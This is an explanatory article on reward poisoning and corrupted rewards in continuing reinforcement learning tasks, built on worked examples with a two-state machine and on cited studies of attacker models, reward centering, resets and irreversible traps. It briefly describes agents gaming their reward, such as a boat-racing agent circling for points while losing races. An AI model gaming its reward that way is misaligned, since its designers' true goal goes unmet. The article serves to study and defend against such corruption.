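# Reward poisoning in continuing reinforcement learning tasks and the long-run average reward objective

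## What are continuing tasks, average reward and reward poisoning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns to act from numerical feedback. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the step, and the surroundings move to a new state, partly by chance. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each action a probability. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP), the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent does not know these probabilities at the start, and it learns which actions are good only from the rewards.

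Reward poisoning is an attack on this feedback. Someone who can alter the rewards before the agent receives them can teach it a bad policy without changing its code or its surroundings. Rewards can also be false without an attacker, when a sensor breaks or a human rater misjudges. The wider term reward corruption covers any difference between the task's true reward and the reward the agent observes. Much of the research on learning from corrupted rewards assumes that the task stops and restarts at regular intervals, but many practical tasks never restart.

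### Episodic and continuing tasks

In an episodic task, such as a video game, interaction is divided into bounded stretches called episodes, and the task resets to a starting state after each one. A continuing task is a single unbroken stream of experience, and every reward in it counts. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) lists inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as tasks in which nobody can reset the environment, because the agent's designer does not control it. The survey *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020) adds manufacturing, power management, traffic control and communication networks. *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) points out that some tasks, such as running a server, eventually end but last so long that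 an endless model fits them better than a bounded one.

Inventory control is an example of a continuing task. The state is the stock on the shelves, the action is the size of the day's order, and the reward is the day's revenue minus the cost of storage and unmet demand. Each order affects the next day's stock, and the warehouse never resets to its opening-day stock. Ad placement is a simpler example. For each page view, a platform picks an ad and earns something if the visitor clicks. If all page views look alike, the task has only one state, and researchers call it a bandit problem. It needs more states if the ads shown now change the audience later, for instance by tiring visitors of one advertiser.

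A continuing task can still contain resets. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu describe a cleaning robot that gets trapped by cables and requests that someone carry it back to its charging dock. The trip is another step in the same task, and the rewards after it matter as much as those before it.

### Discounting and average reward

The sum of an endless stream of rewards usually grows without limit, so it cannot rank policies. The commonest remedy is discounting. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward according to its delay, and the value of a state s becomes

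V(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where E stands for the expected value when the agent starts in s. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away keeps about half of one percent of its weight.

Average reward gives every step the same weight, a contrast that *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) uses to separate the two objectives. The average reward of a policy, ρ, which some papers call the gain, is the limit

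ρ = lim (T → ∞) of (1/T) × E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T].

Any finite stretch of the run, however long and however bad, contributes nothing to this limit. The average-reward objective therefore suits an agent with no natural finishing point. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) calls the average-reward formulation arguably the most important one for the field, though it has received much less attention than the episodic and discounted formulations. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026), the textbook authors Sutton and Barto would remove γ from the problem definition and make average reward the default. *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward* (Naik, 2024) builds algorithms for long-lived agents on the same objective.

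There is a second way to write ρ, and it is the easier one to calculate with. In the long run a policy spends a certain share of its time in each state. These shares form its stationary distribution, μ, and one more step of the policy leaves them unchanged. If r(s) is the mean reward that the policy earns in state s, then

ρ = Σ μ(s) r(s), summed over all states.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, use this form to analyze attacks. It is useful there because an attacker who changes only rewards does not affect the transitions between states. Each policy therefore keeps its μ, and the observed average is a weighted sum of the altered rewards.

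### The two-state machine

For example, a machine can be either Good or Worn. When it is Good, the operator can run it slow or fast. Running it fast earns a higher immediate reward but wears it out sooner. When it is Worn, the only action is repair, which earns no reward and succeeds half the time.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance that the next state is Good | Chance that the next state is Worn |
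|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | slow | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Good | fast | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worn | repair | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two policies to compare are always slow and always fast. In the long run the machine must leave Good as often as it returns. Under slow this gives 0.1 × μ(Good) = 0.5 × μ(Worn), so the machine is Good five sixths of the time and Worn one sixth. The average reward is 5/6 × 0.72 + 1/6 × 0 = 0.6. Under fast the equation is 0.5 × μ(Good) = 0.5 × μ(Worn), so the machine spends half its time in each state and the average reward is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. Slow is the better policy, although fast earns a higher reward on each step in Good.

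### Relative value

The average 0.6 is the same whether the machine starts Good or Worn, yet an operator would plainly rather start with a good one. Relative value, h, measures that preference. It is the total reward an agent collects from a given starting state after subtracting ρ at every step. Other names for it are the bias and the differential value; Rojas and Lee (2025), in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call the underlying sum the differential return. For a fixed policy it satisfies the Poisson equation:

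h(s) = r(s) − ρ + Σ P(s′ | s) h(s′),

where P(s′ | s) is the chance of moving from s to s′ and the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, the relative value of a state is this step's reward, minus the average, plus the expected relative value of the next state. Adding the same constant to every h leaves the equation true, so it fixes only the differences between states. Those differences are enough for choosing actions, as Wan, Naik and Sutton note.

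For the machine the Worn row is the quickest route. The equation there reads h(Worn) = 0 − ρ + 0.5 h(Good) + 0.5 h(Worn), which rearranges to

h(Good) − h(Worn) = 2ρ.

Good is therefore worth 1.2 more than Worn under slow, and 1.0 more under fast. The factor of 2 is the expected number of steps a repair takes, so a worn machine loses two steps of average earnings before it runs again.

Comparing two machines run under slow, one starting Good and the other Worn, gives the same 1.2. They earn 0.72 and 0 on the first step. The first machine's probability of being Good exceeds the second's by 0.4 after one step, 0.16 after two and 0.064 after three, so its expected lead in reward on successive steps is 0.72, 0.288, 0.1152 and so on. Each lead is 0.4 times the one before, and they add up to 1.2.

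Relative values explain why running slow is better. Compare running the machine fast for one step with running it slow for that step, assuming it runs slow ever after. The fast step earns 0.28 more immediately, but it raises the chance of a worn machine from 0.1 to 0.5. A worn machine's relative value is 1.2 lower than a Good one's, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, which outweighs the gain by 0.20. An operator who always runs fast takes this net loss on half of all steps, because the machine is Good half the time, so the average reward is 0.10 lower, at 0.5 instead of 0.6. The Bellman equation for the best policy makes the same comparison in every state. In the form used in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, 2019), it scores each action by its immediate reward plus the expected relative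 value of the next state, and the best policy takes the action with the highest score.

Discounting can reverse the choice. Under slow, the discounted value of Good exceeds that of Worn by 0.72 / (1 − 0.4γ). A fast step earns 0.28 extra and adds 0.4 to the chance of wear, but the loss from wear comes one step later, so it is multiplied by γ. The gain equals the expected discounted loss at γ = 0.7. With a lower γ, the agent runs the machine fast, and with a higher γ, it runs the machine slow, as the average-reward agent does.

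As γ approaches 1, the two objectives converge. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) defines a state's optimal relative value as the limit of its best discounted value minus ρ / (1 − γ) as γ goes to 1. For the machine with γ = 0.99, the discounted values are about 60.20 for Good and 59.01 for Worn. Subtracting 0.6 / (1 − 0.99) = 60 leaves about 0.20 and −0.99, close to the limiting values of 0.2 and −1.0, which differ by 1.2.

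### Connection, speed and regret

A continuing task, as defined so far, may not have a single best average reward. Wan, Naik and Sutton observe that if its states fall into two groups with no way to move between them, there are in effect two tasks with unrelated averages. Theorems about continuing tasks therefore begin with an assumption about movement between states.

A task is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy can get from one to the other. It is ergodic, a stronger condition, if every policy keeps visiting all the states without locking into a fixed cycle. The two-state machine is ergodic, but adding an "idle" action that keeps a good machine Good forever would make it non-ergodic, because a policy that always idles would never return to Worn. The task would still be communicating, because other policies could reach Worn. Many results need only a slightly looser condition,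 weakly communicating, which also allows states that every policy eventually leaves for good. If a task is not even weakly communicating, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu give the example of Hopper, a simulated robot that cannot get up after a fall, so one early mistake can determine the rest of the run.

Two quantities describe how much the current state matters. The span is the largest relative value minus the smallest, so it is 1.2 for the machine under the slow policy. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the diameter, D, which is the expected number of steps between the hardest two states to connect, using the best policy for the trip. For the machine, D = 2, because repair takes two steps on average and running fast wears out a good machine in two.

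When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span of the best policy never exceeds the diameter D, a known result that Zurek and Chen rely on. This is because an agent in a poor state can always travel to the best one, losing at most ρ per step for at most D steps. For the machine, that limit is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the span equals it because the machine earns no reward on the way from Worn to Good.

The mixing time is the number of steps a policy needs before its starting state stops mattering. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) counts the steps until, from any start, the probability of any set of states is within 1/4 of its long-run share. Under slow, a machine that starts Worn is Good with probability 0.5 after one step and 0.7 after two, against a long-run share of 0.83, so the mixing time is two steps. Under fast, the mixing time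 is one step, because after one step from either state the machine is equally likely to be Good or Worn.

Diameter and mixing time can differ greatly. *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP* (2022) gives an example that can be restated in terms of a machine that breaks down once in a thousand steps and is always repaired on the next step. Reaching the broken state takes a thousand steps on average, so the diameter is 1,000. But after one step it hardly matters whether the machine started out broken or working, so the mixing time is short. The span is also small here. In general, the span is at most a constant multiple of the mixing time, so a task with a huge diameter may still have states of nearly equal value.

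Regret is the reward lost over T steps compared with the best policy, or ρ* × T minus the reward collected, where ρ* is the best average reward per step. An operator who always runs the machine fast has an expected regret of about 0.1 per step, or about 100 after 1,000 steps. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward approaches ρ*. Even with unpoisoned rewards, regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to √(DSAT), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Wei and colleagues credit this bound to Jaksch and colleagues.

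### True and observed reward

All of these definitions assume that the agent observes the task's true reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) drop this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function maps the first to the second. The agent learns from the observed reward, but its designers care about the true reward. One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. In another, from a boat-racing game, an agent circled a lagoon and repeatedly hit the same targets for points while losing every race.

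Corruption is a more serious problem than ordinary noise because it can push the reward in the same direction every time. A noisy sensor reads too high on some days and too low on others, so its errors cancel out over many readings. The largest corruption error, Δ, is the maximum difference between the observed and true mean reward over all states and actions.

Suppose the machine's output meter reads 1.4 whenever the machine runs fast and is accurate otherwise, so Δ = 0.4. The observed average of fast is then 1/2 × 1.4 = 0.7, which is higher than the 0.6 of slow. An agent that learns from the meter will settle on fast, even though the true average of fast is still 0.5.

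How much harm false rewards can do depends on what limits them, and researchers have modelled four main kinds of limit.

| Kind of corruption | What the model fixes | Example in the two-state machine |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker with a target policy | The policy the attacker wants learned, and the margin m by which its observed average must exceed every rival's | The attacker makes the meter show 1.4 on every fast step; fast appears to win by m = 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 |
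| Corruption budget C | The total size of all false changes over the whole run | With C = 20, the attacker can add 0.4 to fifty readings and no more |
| Corruption fraction ε | The share of observed rewards that are false | With ε = 0.05, about 50 of the first 1,000 readings are false, and about 500 of the first 10,000 |
| States that always pay falsely | The states in which every visit gives a wrong reward | The meter jams at 1 whenever the machine is Worn |

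Rakhsha and colleagues study an attacker who wants an agent to follow a target policy. Their agent maximises average reward, whereas earlier work on reward poisoning mostly assumed agents that maximise discounted reward. The attacker knows the true rewards and transition probabilities, but not the agent's algorithm. It can rewrite the reward function before the agent plans, or alter each reward as a learning agent earns it. It also wants to keep the changes small to avoid detection.

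The corruption budget comes from work on bandits. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) is motivated by click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly searches for terms that trigger a rival's advertisement and never clicks on it, so the platform concludes that the advertisement is unpopular. The paper measures the corruption at each step as the largest change the attacker made to the reward of any available option, whether or not the learner chose it. The sum of these changes over the run may not exceed C. The attacker knows the true rewards, the learner's past choices and the probability that the learner will choose each option next, but not the next choice itself.

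Sellers and advertisers in online markets have a motive for such attacks, since they gain from distorting the ratings and click rates that decide who gets shown next, as *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) applies a similar budget to clicks on ranked lists, with a learner that does not know how large C is.

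The letter C has a second meaning in the literature, which matters when comparing results. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) uses C for the number of corrupted episodes, so an episode with one slightly altered reward counts as much as one that is entirely made up. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) measures the size of the changes instead. Only a measure of size applies directly to a continuing task, because it has no episodes to count.

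A corruption fraction suits faults and attacks that continue throughout the run. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025), the learner sees a genuine reward with probability 1 − ε or a false one with probability ε, according to a biased coin flip at every step, where ε is below one half. The attacker can choose any number as the false reward, based on everything that has happened so far. Maity and Mitra cite fake users, biased or malicious human feedback and faulty vehicle sensors as sources of false rewards. If true and false rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the expected total change over T steps is at most εT, which grows with the length of the run. A fixed budget C, spread over the same run, averages C/T per step, which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

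In the case of the robot in the shower, some states always give a false reward. There may be only a few such states, but an agent that returns to one to check its reward gets the same wrong value.

Papers also differ on which reward they use to calculate regret. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme count the altered reward as what the learner earns, whereas Everitt and colleagues count only true reward. Under a corruption budget C, the two versions of regret differ by at most 2C, because the false changes can shift the learner's total by at most C and the total of any fixed rival by at most C. When the corruption never stops, the difference can grow without limit. With the meter that reads 1.4, an agent that runs the machine fast for 10,000 steps has lost about 1,000 units of true reward, while its regret in observed reward is close to zero.

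## What changes when no episode ever ends?

An episode boundary limits how many steps count, lets the agent finish the task, for instance by reaching a goal, and returns the environment to a starting state. A continuing task has no such boundary, which changes the effects of false rewards. Because the agent cannot end the task, an error that is equal on every step no longer changes which policy is best. That error can still overwhelm a learning algorithm, since no horizon limits the sum of rewards. A bad decision made under false rewards may also be impossible to undo, because nothing resets the environment.

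### Constant offsets

Suppose a fault adds the same number c to every reward. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights μ(s) add up to 1, so the observed average is

Σ μ(s) (r(s) + c) = ρ + c.

Adding a constant c to every reward raises every policy's average by exactly c, so the ranking does not change. If the two-state machine's meter reads 0.3 too high on every step, slow appears to earn 0.9 and fast 0.8, so slow still leads by 0.1. Relative values do not change either, because the Poisson equation subtracts the average reward, which has also risen by 0.3. The largest error Δ is 0.3 here and does not affect the ranking. The earlier fault, with a Δ of 0.4, reversed the ranking because it affected only the fast steps.

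In an episodic task, the offset adds c times the number of steps to the total reward, and the agent often controls the number of steps. Suppose one policy reaches a goal in 5 steps for a total reward of 1, while another wanders for 20 steps and earns nothing. The table shows how an offset of 0.1 per step affects each policy, first in a single episode and then when the task restarts immediately and repeats forever.

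| Policy | Steps | True total | Total with offset | True average | Average with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Wander | 20 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.1 |

In the episodic version, wandering earns more than going to the goal once the offset exceeds 1/15, or about 0.067. A negative offset can also make the wrong policy optimal if the agent can quit early. With an offset of −0.3 per step, going to the goal earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while quitting after one step earns −0.3. If every episode had the same length, the offset would add the same amount to each policy's return and would not change which policy is best.

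*ProRL* (2026) describes this problem in software that recommends a path of successive items to a user. Each step earns a positive reward on average, so the learner can raise its total by making paths longer instead of better. The remedy is to subtract the average step reward from every step, so that a longer path brings no expected gain. The same subtraction can ruin a different episodic task. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent on a grid that receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is the shortest route. Subtracting the average turns every reward into zero, and all routes become equally good. Whether to subtract the average therefore depends on whether the designer meant the constant reward to influence the length of the path.

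The standard reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, includes a constant of this kind. On each step the robot receives its forward speed, minus a penalty for large actions, plus 1 unless it falls on that step. In the episodic version a fall ends the episode, so the robot loses the constant for every remaining step, and standing still for a full episode earns about 1,000. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) turned the task into a continuing one, in which a fall only moves the robot back to its starting pose. The robot then collected the constant on almost every step whatever it did. It learned to dive forward, fall and start again, because diving is faster than hopping. Its average reward was higher than the episodic learner's in most runs, but it earned less than 1,000 between falls.

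Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant from the reward and added a penalty of 500 for each fall, and the continuing learner then performed as well as the episodic one. In a continuing task, a designer who wants to discourage falls has to penalize the fall itself. An attacker faces the same constraint. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the long-run ranking of policies, so the false rewards have to favor some states or actions over others.

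### Reward centering

An offset leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it much harder to learn. Most practical algorithms use discounting even in continuing tasks. When γ is close to 1, each discounted value is roughly the relative value h(s) plus ρ / (1 − γ), a 1962 result by David Blackwell that Naik and colleagues build on. The term ρ / (1 − γ) is the same in every state, so it doesn't help the agent choose actions, and an offset c adds c / (1 − γ) to it. For the machine under slow with γ = 0.99, an offset of 8 raises the discounted values from about 60.20 and 59.01 to 860.20 and 859.01. The gap that guides the agent is still 1.19, but an estimation error of one percent is now 8.6, large enough to hide it. In an episode of 20 steps, the same offset could add at most 160.

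Offsets also distort the early choices of a learner whose estimates start at zero. If every reward is 8 too high, the first action it tries soon looks far better than the untried ones, so it repeats that action except when it explores at random. If every reward is 8 too low, each action looks worse after a trial, so the learner tends to try the others.

Reward centering removes most of the problem by subtracting an estimate of the average reward, R̄, from each reward before the agent learns from it. An offset raises R̄ and the rewards together, so the difference stays the same. The simplest estimate is a running average, which moves a small fraction β of the way towards each new reward:

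R̄ ← R̄ + β (R − R̄).

The running average R̄ estimates the reward the agent currently receives, which may differ from what the policy being evaluated would receive. In one seven-state test, Naik and colleagues evaluated a policy with an average reward of 0.25 using data from another policy that moved more often towards the higher-reward end, and R̄ settled near 0.5. An error of k in R̄ shifts every value by the same constant, k / (1 − γ). This slows learning but does not change which action has the highest value.

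Their second design takes the correction from the values themselves. It extends Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(S, A) of the discounted reward that follows each action A in each state S. After a step with reward R to a new state S′, the centered version computes

δ = R − R̄ + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A),

where the maximum runs over the actions a available in S′. It then adds αδ to Q(S, A) and ηαδ to R̄, where α and η set the speed of learning. The quantity δ is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate. If rewards are persistently higher than expected, δ stays positive and R̄ rises until it absorbs most of the surplus.

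Naik and colleagues prove that the version with one table entry per state-action pair converges if the agent's behavior can lead from any pair to any other. R̄ does not converge exactly to the true average. Their formula implies that an offset c shifts the final values by c / (1 − γ + ηn), where n is the number of state-action pairs. With 100 pairs, η = 1/16 and γ = 0.99, an offset of 8 shifts them by about 1.3 instead of 800.

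Their main experiment used a queuing task. Each job has one of four priorities, worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 if the agent accepts it, and the agent must decide whether to give the job one of a limited number of servers. They created five variants by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, and ran each variant 50 times for 80,000 steps. Before comparing the results, they subtracted the offset from the agents' rewards. Standard Q-learning behaved very differently across the variants, while centered Q-learning produced nearly the same learning curve on all five.

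The sizes of the learned values in the unshifted task fit the explanation:

| Discount factor γ | Typical value without centering | Typical value with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 4.8 | about 0.2 |
| 0.9 | about 27 | about 0.1 |
| 0.99 | about 268 | about 0.4 |
| 0.999 | about 1,430 | about 0.5 |

The first three uncentered values imply an average reward of about 2.4 to 2.7 per step. At γ = 0.999, the constant should be near 2,700, roughly twice what the learner had reached after 80,000 steps. This suggests that it was still learning the constant, which does not affect its choice of actions.

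The pattern held in Catch, a game in which the agent moves a crate to catch falling fruit. With unshifted rewards, uncentered learning with a linear model did well even at high discount factors. When Naik and colleagues shifted the rewards, for instance by −2, its performance varied widely, and centering removed the variation. They found the same with a neural network.

Centering is limited as a defense against corruption. It subtracts the same number from all rewards, so it cannot correct an error that affects only some actions. If the meter reads 1.4 on fast steps and is accurate otherwise, centering lowers the observed averages of 0.7 and 0.6 by the same amount, and fast still appears better. For the same reason, centering cannot correct for states that always give false rewards.

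The estimate R̄ can also become unstable in large neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) point out that δ can mean either the gap between target and estimate or the actual change in the estimate after an update, divided by the step size. In a table the two are equal. In a network they differ, because one update changes many estimates at once. When Rojas and Lee used the gap to update R̄ in an average-reward algorithm, which keeps a similar running estimate, R̄ could diverge on the Atari game Breakout. Using the actual change reduced the instability. With centered, discounted learning on Pong, updating with the gap remained stable, but using the actual change performed better.

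### Offsets in larger tasks

The 2025 study of continuing tasks by Wan and colleagues tested offsets on a larger scale, using 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games. The researchers ran each algorithm ten times per task, for 3 million steps on the robot tasks in the main comparisons. For the offset test, they added 100 to every reward in the robot tasks, a huge shift given that good policies for the walking robots earn about 3 to 15 per step. They then subtracted the 100 from the score and measured how much of the agent's advantage over random behavior had disappeared. A loss of 100% means the agent ended up no better than random.

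| Algorithm | Humanoid, standard | Humanoid, centered | Hopper, standard | Hopper, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −106% | −3% | −54% | −1% |
| TD3 | −132% | −8% | −70% | −3% |
| SAC | −114% | −3% | −21% | 0% |
| PPO | −46% | −2% | −28% | +1% |

Humanoid is a two-legged walking robot, and the four algorithms are standard methods for controlling continuous movements. In the ten robot tasks with some form of reset, centering kept the effect of adding or subtracting 100 within ±8%. Results were less consistent in the tasks without resets. In Swimmer, a snake-like robot, the change ranged from −19% to +134% even with centering. No algorithm learned to swim reasonably well in most runs, so the advantage over random behavior was small and percentage changes in it are unreliable.

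Centering makes a learner almost immune to reward offsets, but a longer horizon can still hurt its performance. Naik and colleagues had seen no loss of performance with centering as γ approached 1 in their small tasks. In larger tasks, Wan and colleagues found that raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 still hurt some centered algorithms, though usually far less than uncentered ones. On Humanoid, performance fell by 3% to 13% with centering and by 42% to 75% without it.

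### Learning without resets

Resets matter even when every reward is correct. Wan and colleagues compared tasks with no resets, tasks in which certain events trigger a reset, and tasks in which the agent decides when to reset.

In the five tasks without resets, none of the four algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs of Swimmer, of a humanoid that has to stand up, or of a four-legged robot called Ant. The researchers then reset the robots at random with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. At the best of these rates, SAC's advantage over random behavior grew by 1,384% in Swimmer, 201% in the standing task and 150% in Ant. They traced the benefit to two causes:

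- The humanoid spent long periods in a small set of low positions, although it could have escaped, and resets moved it out.
- The swimmer's recorded angle drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns, so the agent kept meeting numbers it had never seen. Resets kept the angle near its starting value. Recording it within a single turn instead also brought large gains for three of the four algorithms.

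Farrahi and Mahmood found the same weakness in a robot arm that has to reach a series of targets. The agent learned well when the arm was reset every 50 steps, but without resets most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly. The arm often froze in one position or got stuck at a joint limit. Their tests suggest that the agent relies so heavily on a few high estimates among its learned values that it stops exploring. In simulation, making its actions more random whenever performance stalled restored the lost performance.

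These reset comparisons suggest why recovery from reward poisoning could be slow, although neither study planted false rewards in them or measured recovery from an attack. An agent that false rewards have led into a poor part of the task must find its own way out, and the agents tested without resets often failed to do so even with accurate rewards. A reset would have returned them to a better place without any learning.

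When falls or flips triggered a reset with a penalty of 10, agents trained on the continuing task usually earned more reward and reset more often than agents trained on the episodic version. On Humanoid, SAC earned 8.01 per step with about 164 resets in 10,000 steps, compared with 6.16 per step and 1.4 resets after episodic training. In a separate test, raising the reset penalty from 1 to 100 cut SAC's resets from 215 to 2.2, while its reward excluding the penalty barely changed. Because the reward for this one rare event strongly affects behavior, a small error in it could have a large effect.

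Letting the agent choose when to reset gave mixed results. It improved PPO's performance on Ant and on a running robot, but made all four algorithms do much worse on Humanoid. There, DDPG reset about 3,100 times in 10,000 steps and earned 4.1 per step, less than the roughly 4.6 that random actions earn when falls trigger the resets. Resets that the agent controls protect less well against false rewards, because the agent uses those same rewards to learn when to reset.

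### Traps

An agent loses only time in a bad state that it can leave. *ReBound* (2026), a method for learning fast driving without resets, treats collisions this way. Counting a collision as the end of the task would ignore everything the car could earn after recovering, so *ReBound* subtracts only the reward lost to the delay. Wear in the two-state machine works the same way and reduces the total reward by 1.2 each time.

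Other damage lasts. Naik gives the example of a Mars rover that damages a sensor by hitting a rock and then has to use that sensor on every later trip. In chess, each game starts afresh, so a blunder cannot affect the next one.

To see what this does to poisoning, suppose that each fast choice has a probability of 0.001 of breaking the machine permanently, after which every reward is zero. The meter that reads 1.4 on fast steps misleads the operator into 500 fast choices before someone repairs it. If the machine could not break, each of these choices would cost 0.20, for a total of 100. With the risk of a permanent breakdown, the probability that the machine does not survive is

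1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

A broken machine loses 0.6 on every later step. The expected loss is therefore about 0.24 per step for the rest of the run, or 2,400 over the next 10,000 steps and 24,000 over the next 100,000. The attacker's total change to the rewards stays at 500 × 0.4 = 200. If the operator received a working machine at the start of every 1,000-step episode, the loss from one breakdown would be at most about 600.

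Such a trap is hard to detect even from accurate rewards. Always running fast now has a true average reward of zero, because a breakdown is certain eventually. But an operator who chooses fast 500 times has a 61% chance of seeing no breakdown, and the true rewards average about 0.5 until one happens.

Most theorems about learning in continuing tasks rule this case out by assumption. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions under which Differential Q-learning, an average-reward algorithm by Wan, Naik and Sutton, finds the best average reward. The task must be communicating, and the learner must keep updating every state-action pair, with none updated vanishingly rarely compared with the others. The breakable machine violates both conditions because no action leads out of the broken state,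 and after a breakdown the learner can never try slow again. The convergence theorem for reward centering also excludes the machine, since the theorem requires a path from every state-action pair to every other. Regret bounds that contain the diameter D guarantee nothing here, because the machine can never get from broken to Good, which makes D infinite.

The trap also violates the looser condition, weakly communicating. To meet it, every policy would have to leave Good and Worn permanently at some point, but an operator who always runs slow keeps returning to them. Wan and colleagues designed their no-reset tasks to meet this condition. For example, they widened the range of Ant's leg joints so that it could right itself after flipping over. Their results therefore show how hard it is to escape bad states when escape is possible, but do not measure irreversible loss.

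The reward rule can also create a trap, even when every physical state remains reachable. Kazemi and colleagues study rewards that depend on past events, so the agent's state has to include a memory of what has happened. If the rule is "never run the machine fast", one fast step records a violation in memory that no later action can erase. A single false reward that leads the operator to take that step could therefore forfeit all the reward that follows. Kazemi and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting their method to rules that no finite stretch of behavior can break, such as a requirement that something eventually happens, and by designing the memory so that the combined task stays communicating.

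## How far does a reward error move the long-run average?

If rewards are wrong by at most Δ, a policy's long-run average reward shifts by at most Δ. An agent that knows how its actions move it between states, but optimizes the false rewards, loses at most 2Δ per step on average. In a task that mixes slowly, though, even a small reward error can greatly change the relative values the agent uses to choose actions.

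### A fixed policy

Let e(s) be the observed mean reward minus the true mean reward that a policy receives in state s. False rewards leave the policy's stationary distribution μ unchanged, so its observed average is

Σ μ(s) (r(s) + e(s)) = ρ + Σ μ(s) e(s).

Reward errors shift a policy's long-run average reward by the mean error, weighted by the share of time the policy spends in each state. If no error is larger than Δ, the shift is at most Δ, because the shares add up to 1. An error of 1 in a single state moves the average by 0.001 if the policy visits that state once in a thousand steps, and by 0.5 if it spends half its time there.

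Average reward and relative values are both linear in the rewards, so doubling every error doubles the shift in the average, and the effects of separate errors add up. One can therefore treat an error as a reward with its own average and relative values. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the same linearity to combine a reward with a second signal.

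### An agent that optimizes false rewards

Write ρ̂ for observed averages. Let π* be the policy with the best true average and π̂ the policy with the best observed average, which the agent chooses. Then

ρ(π*) ≤ ρ̂(π*) + Δ ≤ ρ̂(π̂) + Δ ≤ ρ(π̂) + 2Δ.

The middle step holds because π̂ looks at least as good to the agent as any other policy. The other two hold because any one policy's average shifts by at most Δ. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the same argument for discounted tasks, where the policy that is optimal in a wrong model falls short of the true optimum by at most twice the error in evaluating a single policy.

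The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose a platform chooses between two ads that earn 0.59 and 0.40 per view. If errors of Δ = 0.1 make the better ad appear to earn 0.49 and the worse one 0.50, the platform picks the worse ad and loses 0.19 per view, almost 2Δ.

The loss is usually smaller than 2Δ. If we use the actual shifts instead of Δ in the same chain of inequalities, the loss is at most the shift in the average of π̂ minus the shift in the average of π*. For the meter that reads 1.4 on fast steps, 2Δ is 0.8, but the false readings raise the average of fast by only 0.2 and leave the average of slow unchanged. The loss is therefore at most 0.2, and its actual value is 0.1.

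The 2Δ bound assumes that the agent knows the transitions. If running fast can permanently break the machine, an agent that knows this would run it slowly despite the false meter, because even the observed long-run average reward for running fast is zero. An agent that is still learning about breakdowns does not have this protection.

### Errors in different states

Suppose a fault pays x in Worn, where the true reward is 0. Slow spends one sixth of its time in Worn and fast spends half, so the observed averages become

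slow: 0.6 + x/6, fast: 0.5 + x/2.

This fault raises the apparent average reward of the fast policy by x/3 relative to the slow policy, so fast appears better when x exceeds 0.3. At exactly 0.3, both policies appear to earn 0.65. The next table compares this fault with three others.

| False amount x added to | Observed average of slow | Observed average of fast | Fast looks better when |
|---|---|---|---|
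| Every step in Worn | 0.6 + x/6 | 0.5 + x/2 | x > 0.3 |
| Fast steps only | 0.6 | 0.5 + x/2 | x > 0.2 |
| Every step in Good | 0.6 + 5x/6 | 0.5 + x/2 | x < −0.3 |
| Every step | 0.6 + x | 0.5 + x | never |

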